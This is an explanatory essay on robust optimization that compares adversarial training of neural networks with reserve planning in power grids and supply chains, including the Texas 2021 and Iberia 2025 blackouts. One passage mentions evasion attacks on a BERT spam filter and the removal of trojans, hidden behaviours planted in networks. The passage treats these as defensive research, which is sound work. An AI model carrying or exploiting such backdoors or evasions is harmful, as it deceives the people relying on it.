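Most of these tests use image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "black swan". A classifier is usually a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the network's errors on labeled examples. The network's input for a typical picture is a list of 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255, which give the strength of three colors at each of 224 × 224 points.

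An attacker can make an accurate network fail with tiny, well-chosen changes to these numbers. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classifies 76 percent of unaltered pictures on the ImageNet test, but its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker can change each number by up to 4.

Adversarial training prepares the network for the worst such change to each training picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; \ell(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

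Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $\ell$ is the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the dominant approach and traces it to robust optimization. The permitted changes form an uncertainty set around each picture. The norm $\|\delta\|$, a measure of the size of a change, gives the set its shape, and the radius $\varepsilon$ gives its size. Three norms are common:

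- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one number, so the set is a box.
- The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the set is a ball, the simplest ellipsoid.
- The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which limits the total deviation much as Bertsimas and Sim's budget does.

An $L_2$ radius of 2,400 lets an attacker change every number by about 6, or switch 88 numbers from one end of the scale to the other.

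The link to earlier methods is exact for a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum $\sum_j w_j x_j$ and chooses between two labels by its sign. An attacker who can change each input $x_j$ by at most $\varepsilon$ (an $L_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$) can move this sum toward the wrong label by at most $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. The classifier withstands every such attack if the sum is on the correct side of zero by more than this amount, which is the same reserve that the box uncertainty set required in a linear constraint.

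Neural networks have no such formula, so training approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into the set whenever it leaves. The result is usually a network that resists the attacks tried on it but has not been proven to resist every change in the set. Even a perfect solution would not guarantee resistance to changes outside the set, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* says include differences in lighting, weather, rotation and scale.

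### Warped pictures, fog and snow

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against one type of attack at a time and tested them on 32 attacks, covering five types at several strengths. The types were three norm-bounded attacks, elastic attacks (which warp the picture) and JPEG attacks (which alter it in its compressed form). Training against strong warping generally improved accuracy on strongly warped pictures but reduced it on every other type. Training against $L_2$ attacks transferred better to other types. It protected slightly less than $L_\infty$ training against $L_\infty$ attacks but more against all the others.

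In a larger study later that year, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang and colleagues added attacks that simulate fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. They withheld these three attacks, along with the JPEG, warping and $L_1$ attacks, from the main training runs. They scored each network against every attack on a scale where 100 is the best accuracy they reached by training on that attack directly.

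| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against $L_\infty$ attacks | Average score against six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, radius 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

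A modest amount of robust training tripled the networks' score against attacks left out of training. $L_2$ training did even better and helped substantially against every withheld attack except fog. Snow and warping are very different from small changes to individual pixel values, so this supports the claim that a reserve held for one hazard can help against others.

But a wider uncertainty set did not keep adding protection. When the $L_\infty$ radius rose from 4 to 16, the score against $L_\infty$ attacks rose by 17 points, and the average score against the withheld attacks fell by almost 5. Testing only against $L_\infty$ attacks would have shown a steady improvement. In the antenna designs, protection did extend to much larger errors, but those were errors of the same kind.

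Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks together took twice as much computation as training against $L_2$ attacks alone and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. By contrast, AugMix, a method that trains on randomly altered pictures and uses no attacks, raised another network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Which disturbances gained

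In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published an expanded version of the study under the same title. It uses the full ImageNet test and eight withheld attacks, and its figures are lower because it reports plain accuracy instead of a relative score. The table shows results for ResNet-50 after standard training, $L_\infty$ training with a radius of 8, and $L_2$ training.

| Withheld attack | Standard | $L_\infty$ training | $L_2$ training |
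|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (alters the compressed picture) | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood (overlays rings) | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch (shifts colors in horizontal bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic (warps the picture) | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel (makes the picture blocky) | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor (overlays patterned noise) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
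| Kaleidoscope (overlays colored polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Robust training made every attack at least slightly less effective, but the gains ranged from less than 1 point to almost 40. $L_2$ training helped most against JPEG attacks, possibly because the transform behind JPEG compression roughly preserves the $L_2$ size of a change, which makes these attacks more like $L_2$ attacks than they appear. Robust training was almost useless against polygons and Gabor noise.

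Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.1 percent to 54.5 percent with $L_\infty$ training and 56.1 percent with $L_2$ training. The $L_\infty$-trained network classified 38.9 percent of pictures correctly under an $L_\infty$ attack with half the radius used in training, but an average of 10 percent under the withheld attacks.

Some networks resisted the withheld attacks without any adversarial training. The best network in the study, DINOv2, averaged about 27 percent after large-scale training on unlabeled pictures. A large network called ConvNeXt-V2 averaged 19.2 percent despite having no resistance to $L_\infty$ attacks. These results show that resistance to an unlisted disturbance can come from something other than an uncertainty set. They don't show that general training is better than robust training, because these networks are much larger than ResNet-50. Combining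 the two approaches also helped. On a smaller set of pictures, $L_\infty$ training alone gave 37.3 percent against withheld attacks, PixMix, a method of altering training pictures, gave 15.0 percent, and both together gave 45.1 percent.

### Spam filters and language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show a similar pattern in text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) studied a spam filter built on BERT, a language model that classifies text. Spammers try to evade such filters by altering their messages. The researchers trained the filter against two kinds of alteration, including inserted characters, tested it on seven others, and compared it with a filter trained against all nine.

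The partly trained filter was at most 2.3 points worse on five of the withheld alterations, such as deleted or swapped characters. It was 4.0 points worse on reordering, which works differently, and 19.8 points worse on homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. The study concludes that the protection is "class-bounded", meaning that it extends to related alterations but much less to those that work differently.

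*destroR* (2025) reports that training Bengali language models against specific attacks also made other attacks less successful. This evidence is weaker because the study had not yet tested the same models without that training. Resistance also varied widely by model. After adversarial training, one attack still fooled the most resistant model 40.2 percent of the time and another model 64.2 percent.

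For models that write text, the evidence is more mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which adversarial training often helped protect such models against several types of attack but made them somewhat less useful. But Casper, Schulze and colleagues say in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) that adversarial training has not worked well in practice against failures that differ from the attacks used in training.

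Casper and colleagues moved the uncertainty set from the network's input to its internal calculations. Their method disturbs those calculations during training, so the trainer doesn't need to know which input would cause a failure. They used it to defend against classes of attack withheld from training and to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a network. They call the method promising but don't claim that it covers every failure.

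### When robustness to one attack rules out another

In the elastic experiments, protection against warping made other attacks more effective. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable. In their example, a classifier has to guess a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, from two kinds of evidence:

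- one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise;
- $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sum of the weak features has a mean of $300y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 percent of the time.

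An $L_\infty$ attacker with a radius of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature slightly and move the mean of their sum from 300 to $-300$, but can't change the sign of $x_0$. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ from 1 to $-1$, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. A classifier can therefore resist the $L_\infty$ attacker by relying on $x_0$ or the $L_1$ attacker by relying on the sum. It can't resist both:

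1. Suppose $y = +1$ and the $L_\infty$ attacker shifts the weak features. Then $x_0 = +1$ with probability $p_0$, and each weak feature has mean $-\eta$.
2. Suppose $y = -1$ and the $L_1$ attacker flips $x_0$. Again $x_0 = +1$ with probability $p_0$, and each weak feature has mean $-\eta$.
3. The classifier sees exactly the same distribution in both cases, although the correct labels differ. If it answers $+1$ with probability $q$, its error rates are $1 - q$ and $q$, which add up to 1.
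4. The same holds with the labels reversed. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh stress that real data are more complicated, and they found a milder conflict in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, a network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks was right 71.0 percent of the time under those attacks, but only 16.4 percent when the attacker could choose between $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ for each picture. A network trained against both reached 61.1 percent under the same choice. Without any conflict it could have reached 66.2 percent, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on $L_1$ attacks alone. Training against the second attack too therefore restored most of the protection, as defenders of robust methods would expect.

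However, planning for two hazards separately doesn't always protect against both at once. Tramèr and Boneh trained another network against both $L_\infty$ attacks and small rotations and shifts of the picture. The network classified 65.7 percent of pictures correctly when the attacker chose one or the other, but only 56.0 percent when the attacker could mix weaker versions of both. Spare pumps can also fall short when a breakdown happens during a heat wave.

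Tests can also overstate the robustness that training provides. Networks trained to classify handwritten digits under $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together were only about 50 percent accurate when Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients. The networks had seemed to resist all three types of attack because training had partly masked the gradients that gradient-based attacks follow. A planner who uses the same search to design a system and to check it may therefore overestimate the protection, even inside the uncertainty set.

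### Training for the worst listed group

Adversarial training changes individual pictures. Group distributionally robust training, or group DRO, instead allows for a change in how often different kinds of picture appear. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$. Their ambiguity set contains every mixture of these groups. For any mixture with proportions $q_1, \dots, q_m$, the expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group:

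$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \;=\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Training minimizes the right-hand side. A network that does well on every group also does well on any mixture of them.

One test used Waterbirds, a data set made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, where few blond people were men, and to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, where words like "never" usually signaled a contradiction.

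| Task | Standard, average | Standard, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Hair color | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose by 27.7 points, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 points. This is strong evidence that a distributionally robust method can correct for wrong probabilities when the planner knows which groups matter.

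Minimizing the worst group's loss was not enough, because large networks can memorize their training pictures, which brings the loss close to zero in every group. Without extra measures, standard training and group DRO each got only 41.1 percent of the worst group right in the hair color test. Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely, for example by ending training early. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that low training loss in small groups doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data.

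### New groups and unknown groups

A photograph of a waterbird inside a boathouse belongs to none of the four Waterbirds groups. Every mixture in the ambiguity set gives it zero probability, so good performance on the worst listed group doesn't guarantee that the network will classify it correctly. The network may still recognize the bird, since training has discouraged it from relying on water and land backgrounds. But it might have learned to separate the bird from those two backgrounds without learning to ignore an unfamiliar one, such as the inside of a boathouse. Sagawa and colleagues say their supplementary experiments suggest group DRO can tolerate imperfectly specified groups, but they leave changes beyond the listed groups to future work.

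The groups may also be unknown from the start. Suppose every waterbird in the training data were on water and every landbird on land. The rules "look at the bird" and "look at the background" would fit every picture equally well, and no calculation on those pictures alone could show which rule will keep working on new ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, that it is impossible to identify misleading features without additional information.

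Researchers therefore look for the additional information elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes some methods that learn to guess the groups from a small labeled sample and others that group pictures by the parts the network relied on. These methods can find groups that nobody has labeled, but only if the existing pictures contain some trace of them.

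Correcting for one known group can also worsen performance on an unknown one. *ExMap* (2024) reports a test on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and an object beside the car are misleading clues. Retraining the last layer of a network to ignore the background made it rely more on the object than a network with standard training did, and retraining it to ignore the object made it rely more on the background. This method was not group DRO, so the result doesn't show how group DRO would behave. The mechanism is the same, though, as when the utility spent its chemical budget on pumps. Retraining removed one easy source of accuracy, and the network made up for part of the loss by relying more on another that the retraining didn't target.

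*Peel, Don't Whack* describes a more complete remedy, training on edited pictures that change the misleading feature but keep the label. If the edits cover every way that feature can vary, the network learns to ignore it. However, someone still has to suspect the feature first, and the edits may miss some variations.

### How far this applies to pumps and bridges

In these experiments, robust training usually gave some protection against withheld disturbances, but much less than training on them directly. Protection carried over best to disturbances that acted on the input in a similar way to those used in training. Robust training sometimes made models more vulnerable to withheld disturbances when resisting them required relying on different features.

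All the withheld disturbances still reached the network through quantities it already processed. A snowy photograph is 150,528 numbers, just like a clear one, so snow is closer to the water utility's heat wave than to a supplier missing from its model. A better parallel to the supplier would be a camera that loses power, which no set of altered pictures protects against. The experiments are therefore not evidence against the critics' proof about dedicated margins.

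The results might also understate how well protection carries over in physical systems. Ten spare units of pumping capacity meet ten units of extra demand whatever causes it, whereas a neural network has no single reserve that works so predictably. The attacks also searched for the worst possible disturbance, which most physical hazards don't do. Kang and colleagues found that random versions of their fog, snow and other new attacks did little harm. However, computer-generated disturbances may differ from real ones, a limitation that *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) acknowledges in its own tests of 23 kinds of disturbance.

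Engineers can copy the experimental design more safely than the numerical results. The utility could plan for high demand alone and then simulate hazards left out of that plan, such as a broken pump or a supplier strike. The test would show which reserves held for high demand also help against those hazards, but it can only cover hazards that somebody can already name.

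## Whether planning for effects covers unknown causes: power grids and supply chains

People who run power grids and supply chains list effects instead of causes to try to avoid naming every hazard. A grid operator who plans for the sudden loss of any one power plant doesn't need to know whether a fire, a software fault or a burst pipe will shut it down.

Defenders of robust methods can argue that planning for a list of effects also covers causes nobody has imagined. Critics can reply that this works only if the effects are on the list, and that an unfamiliar cause may have effects that are not, such as stopping many plants at once.

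### The N-1 rule and operating reserves

A power grid has to match supply to demand every second. If supply falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and a large enough drop makes generators disconnect to avoid damage. Big plants can take hours to start, so operators keep operating reserves, mostly plants that run below full output or can start within minutes. As a last resort, automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

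The N-1 rule sets a minimum for these margins. A grid with N components must keep working after it loses any one of them. Suppose a small grid has five plants of 200 megawatts (MW) each and a demand of 600 MW. The cheapest schedule might run three plants at full output, with no reserve. The table shows how much demand would go unmet before another plant could start.

| Schedule | One plant lost | Two plants lost | Three plants lost |
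|---|---|---|---|
| Three plants at 200 MW | 200 MW | 400 MW | 600 MW |
| Four plants at 150 MW | 0 | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| Five plants at 120 MW | 0 | 0 | 200 MW |

The N-1 rule requires at least the second schedule, in which each plant has 50 MW to spare and any three can replace the fourth. The rule also applies to power lines. If two 400 MW lines supply a city, the operator can send only 400 MW through them in total, because either line might fail and leave the other to carry everything.

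This is robust optimization with outages as the uncertain data. Let plant $i$ produce $p_i$ and hold a reserve of $r_i$, and let the outputs add up to demand. The grid survives the loss of any $K$ plants if

$$\sum_i r_i \;\ge\; \max_{|S| = K}\; \sum_{i \in S} (p_i + r_i).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the $K$ largest values of $p_i + r_i$, because losing a plant removes both its output and its reserve. This sum has the same form as the reserve for Bertsimas and Sim's budget set, with $\Gamma = K$, so the same duality argument applies. A planner with 300 plants can therefore protect against the loss of any three without writing out all 4.5 million combinations.

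The rule is a good example of protection against unknown causes because it applies regardless of why a plant stops. It covers a kind of accident that has never happened before just as well as a familiar one. But the operator has to choose $K$ and correctly calculate how the rest of the grid will respond to the loss.

### Robust unit commitment

Operators usually decide a day ahead which plants to start, a problem called unit commitment. Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, developed a robust version with two stages. The operator first chooses which plants to run, $x$, and then sets their outputs, $y$, after demand $d$ becomes known:

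$$\min_x \Big\{ c^\top x + \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\; \min_{y \in Y(x, d)} b^\top y \Big\}.$$

The first term is the cost of starting the plants and keeping them ready. The rest is the lowest cost of running them under the worst demand in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{D}$. The set $Y(x, d)$ contains the outputs that meet demand without overloading a plant or a line. Net demand, which is consumption minus the output of sources such as wind, is uncertain at each point of the grid. It can vary within a range around its forecast, and a budget limits the total deviation across the grid in each hour, much as in Bertsimas and Sim's set.

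To solve the problem, the computer starts with a trial schedule, searches for a demand that makes that schedule expensive, adds that demand to the problem and finds a better schedule. It repeats these steps until the search finds no worse demand.

The usual alternative is to raise the reserve requirement by a fixed amount. In the five-plant grid, the N-1 schedule with four plants covers the loss of one plant at a demand of 600 MW, but at 660 MW the same loss leaves the grid 60 MW short. An operator could require 60 MW more reserve and start the fifth plant, but that wouldn't help if the plant were behind a line that was already full. The robust model includes the lines and the location of each demand, so it can avoid counting reserve that can't reach the customers who need it.

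Bertsimas and colleagues tested their method on data from the New England grid. The robust schedules cost less on average than schedules based on adjusted reserves, their costs varied less between simulated days, and they were better at avoiding expensive shortfalls. This supports the defenders' claim that protection can pay for itself when it replaces a crude margin. However, the tests varied net demand, so they provide little evidence about what happens when plants fail together.

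The two-stage model also assumes that the operator sees the whole day's demand before setting the day's outputs. In reality, operators learn demand hour by hour, and plants can't change their output instantly. In *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015) used simplified linear rules to make each hour's output depend on what the operator would know by then. They report that in experiments on a real grid with 2,736 nodes, their schedules could significantly outperform two-stage ones in both cost and reliability.

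Another extension deals with demands that move together. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2023) builds its uncertainty set with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how many quantities rise and fall together. The set therefore allows for region-wide changes in wind. In tests on New York data, the resulting schedules protected consumers from potentially high costs in adverse conditions.

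All three models concern demand and renewable output. Unit commitment models also generally use an approximation that holds voltage constant to keep the equations linear. If nothing in the model can change the voltage, the critics' proof implies that no uncertainty set will produce a solution that includes spending on equipment whose only purpose is to control voltage.

### Ford's list of supplier sites

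*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the supply chain of the carmaker Ford, which had more than 50 plants and about 4,400 direct supplier sites. In 2011, floods in Thailand stopped production at a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to halt worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of every direct supplier site would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished.

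The researchers instead asked how a disruption that closed any one site would affect Ford, "regardless of its source". They argue that the damage often depends on how long the site is closed, not why, and that Ford's practical responses are often the same whatever the cause.

Each site has a time to recover, $t$, which is how long it would take to return to full operation. A computer removes one site from the supply network for that time and finds Ford's best response. In the simplest version, product $j$ has demand $d_j$ per week, stock $s_j$ and profit $f_j$ per unit. Site $i$ can make $c_i$ units per week. The computer chooses production $y_{ij}$ and lost sales $l_j$:

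$$\min \sum_j f_j l_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i y_{ij} + l_j \ge d_j t - s_j, \quad \sum_j y_{ij} \le c_i t, \quad y_{ij},\, l_j \ge 0,$$

where $i$ ranges over the sites that still work. Suppose Ford sells 100 units of a product per week and has 150 in stock. If a site closes for four weeks and the only other site can make 40 per week, Ford loses $400 - 150 - 160 = 90$ sales.

Suppliers tend to underestimate how long they would take to recover, so the researchers also calculated a time to survive, the longest closure that causes no loss. In this example, Ford uses 60 units of stock per week, so it can survive for 2.5 weeks. If the time to survive is far longer than the supplier's estimate, an error in that estimate hardly matters. If the time to survive is short, Ford has to question the supplier more closely.

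In one run of the model, the 4,534 sites fell into these groups by the number of vehicle sales Ford would lose:

| Impact of losing the site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| None | 2,773 |
| Very low | 805 |
| Low | 142 |
| Medium | 252 |
| High | 154 |
| Very high | 408 |

Ford had not been monitoring many of the high-risk sites. The damage from losing a site had no correlation with how much Ford spent there, and some of the largest exposures involved cheap, standard parts, including a sensor that the purchasing staff had given little attention. Ford gave about 1,500 more sites a larger share of its risk-management resources. It also found that more than 400 of the sites it was already monitoring posed no significant risk.

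The same calculation would have revealed the water utility's empty chemical store. Removing the supplier gives a time to survive of zero days, so the analyst can find the problem without imagining a strike. The analyst can also easily identify the supplier, since its name is on the utility's invoices. This approach is a real improvement on listing hazards one by one, because much of the list can come from business records.

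But the list also gives a company a reason to cut reserves. Simchi-Levi and colleagues suggest that a long time to survive may reveal wasteful stock, which the company could reduce to save money. That is sensible if the stock only protects against the closure of one site, but an analysis of single closures does not count any benefit the stock provides when two sites close at the same time.

The model can remove several sites at once, but someone has to choose which ones, and 4,400 sites make about 9.7 million pairs. Ford can group sites by region, which covers a flood or an earthquake, but it knows much less about its suppliers' suppliers. If two sites in different countries buy the same chip from one factory, a fire at that factory closes both, and the list of single closures understates the damage.

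A plan can also list the right effect but get its size wrong. Purdue University's *predicting the path to supply chain recovery* reports, from later work with Denso, a large car-parts supplier, that recovering from a 10-day stoppage at a chip factory could take six to twelve months. If the closure in the earlier example lasted 26 weeks instead of four, lost sales would rise from 90 to 1,410.

The Ford study shows that planning by effect can find hidden weaknesses. It doesn't compare losses before and after Ford adopted the method, so it doesn't measure how much damage the method prevented. It also assumes that Ford always finds the best response to a disruption, so its loss estimates are too low if managers respond less well.

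### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, a long spell of cold and freezing rain hit Texas and its neighbors. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards, carried out the official investigation with NERC's regional partners. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was out of service for more than two days. That is nearly half of the grid's record winter demand of 69,871 MW.

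A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,300 MW, so the average outage was equivalent to losing 26 of them. According to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of rolling blackouts to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Blackouts on this scale show how far the losses exceeded the available reserves.

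Grid operators plan for the loss of a plant, but here the cold stopped many at once. It caused problems at 1,045 generating units across Texas and the south central United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021). The cold also raised demand for heating. If a grid had 340 plants of 200 MW, each out of service 10 percent of the time and independently of the others, about 34 would be out on a typical day, and the chance of losing 170 together would be negligible. A shared cause removes that protection, as the heat wave did for the water utility.

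In the first section's terms, the outages exceeded the range that the grid's reserves could cover. Planners also had reason to assign a severe freeze a higher probability, so the failure was partly due to a wrong probability estimate. *FERC releases final report on Texas power outages (2021)* (Donelan, 2021) summarizes FERC's finding that four extreme cold events had threatened the Texas grid within ten years, including one in 2011. The freeze is the weakest example of an unimaginable cause, since investigators had studied the same hazard a decade earlier.

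The plants' stated temperature limits were also wrong. FERC and NERC found that 81 percent of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design minimum, according to Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. These units had about 63,000 MW of capacity across the affected region. More than 20 plants in Texas had no plan for winter weather. An analyst who had modeled the storm's exact temperatures but believed the stated limits would have expected most of the units that froze to keep running.

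### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high, whereas the Texas grid had run short of power. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, and Digital Substation reports that full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The investigators called the day a typical spring day, with solar and wind output within recent ranges, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026).

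ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The panel's two leaders came from operators that the blackout hadn't directly affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe and finds no single cause.

An alternating-current grid carries two kinds of power. Active power, measured in megawatts, does useful work such as heating a kettle. Reactive power, measured in megavars, flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing such work. Too much reactive power raises the voltage, so some equipment has to absorb the excess. Lightly loaded power lines add to the excess because they produce more reactive power than they use.

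That morning, operators noticed oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between distant parts of the grid. They followed an agreed procedure, and it worked. But it also lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Several controls that should have kept the voltage down were weak or slow:

- **Renewable plants** mostly absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant absorbs 10 megavars while producing 100 MW, it absorbs only 5 after cutting its output to 50 MW, even if the grid needs it to absorb more.
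- **Conventional plants** were supposed to adjust to the voltage, but some didn't absorb as much as the rules required. The rules asked them to comply at least 75 percent of the time and attached no financial penalty to falling short.
- **Shunt reactors**, coils that absorb reactive power, needed manual switching. Operators had disconnected some when the oscillations lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

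Spain also had little or no margin between the highest voltage it permitted and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. It let its main 400-kilovolt (kV) network run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV.

Some generation had already disconnected by 12:32:57, when a transformer in Granada went offline and disconnected another 355 MW. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. Nineteen seconds later, high voltage disconnected another 727 MW in Badajoz and, a second after that, 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss left fewer plants absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and within seconds the whole peninsula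 had lost power.

Automatic load shedding started, but ENTSO-E concludes that it couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage. It was meant for power shortages, and disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, which would tend to raise the voltage further at first. The official thresholds for recording a voltage problem were also suited to slower events. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the rules count only violations longer than 30 seconds.

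### Whether more reserve would have helped in Spain

More active-power reserve would probably not have prevented the Iberian blackout by itself. Reserve replaces lost active power, but the plants were disconnecting because of high voltage, and adding active power doesn't absorb reactive power. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, also described the event as a reactive power problem. It had an interest in the outcome, since it blamed power plants for disconnecting too early and absorbing too little reactive power.

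The independent panel's closest finding is that even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to the passages quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to slow changes in frequency. The panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem.

The answer depends partly on what provides the reserve. A gas plant that runs below full output to keep some megawatts in reserve can also absorb reactive power, a second margin that the N-1 calculation for megawatts doesn't count. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, notes that Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units for that day than on any other recorded day in 2025. One unit had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. A few more gas plants might have helped if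 they had absorbed the reactive power the rules required. The same reserve from batteries without voltage control would have helped much less.

Of the three kinds of omission, a missing mechanism best describes the Iberian failure. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations that morning had found the grid secure under the N-1 rule. The first major loss was a single transformer with 355 MW behind it, which looks like the kind of event the rule covers. The grid failed because the remaining plants disconnected one after another instead of holding the voltage down.

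Some of the missing information was more ordinary and involved wrong values for quantities that engineers already knew about. pv magazine reports that many generators had protection settings that didn't match the rules or the grid's needs, and that operators couldn't see in real time how far short the plants' reactive power fell. According to Balkan Green Energy News, a Spanish government committee found that some units produced reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb it.

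The defenders' claim that planning for effects covers unknown causes therefore holds only if the list includes the losses that occur and the calculation correctly predicts what follows them. In Texas, the list didn't include the loss of so many plants together. In Spain, the early losses looked ordinary, but the calculation didn't show that they would make other plants stop too.

### A larger model and the rules that followed

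Neither case shows what a larger robust optimization model would have done, because the investigations didn't compare the actual schedules with robust ones. In Texas, an uncertainty set that allowed for the loss of half the plants would have required a huge reserve, but spare plants of the same design would have faced the same cold. Preparing plants for winter would have been more useful, but work such as insulating pipes can't be done by the next day, and a scheduling model doesn't include it among its decisions.

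In Spain, planning for a wider range of demand might have led the operator to run more gas plants and so gain some voltage control by accident. But a model that held voltage constant would have shown no benefit from connecting another reactor. As with buckling in trusses, the model's designers would have had to add to the equations both reactive power and the settings at which generators disconnect before they could make the plan robust to errors in those settings.

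The rules that followed mostly protect specific margins. The Texas investigation made 28 recommendations, including stronger standards for preparing plants for winter and for coordinating the gas and electricity systems, according to ps-wiki's *2021 texas winter storm*. A 2021 Texas law also requires power plants to prepare for severe weather. Such preparation makes one cold spell less likely to stop many plants, which extra reserve from similar plants could not do.

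Spain changed its voltage rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, which the law did not allow at the time of the blackout, according to Strategic Energy (2025). The European panel has since recommended better voltage control by generators, corrected protection settings, and defense plans that can handle fast voltage changes.

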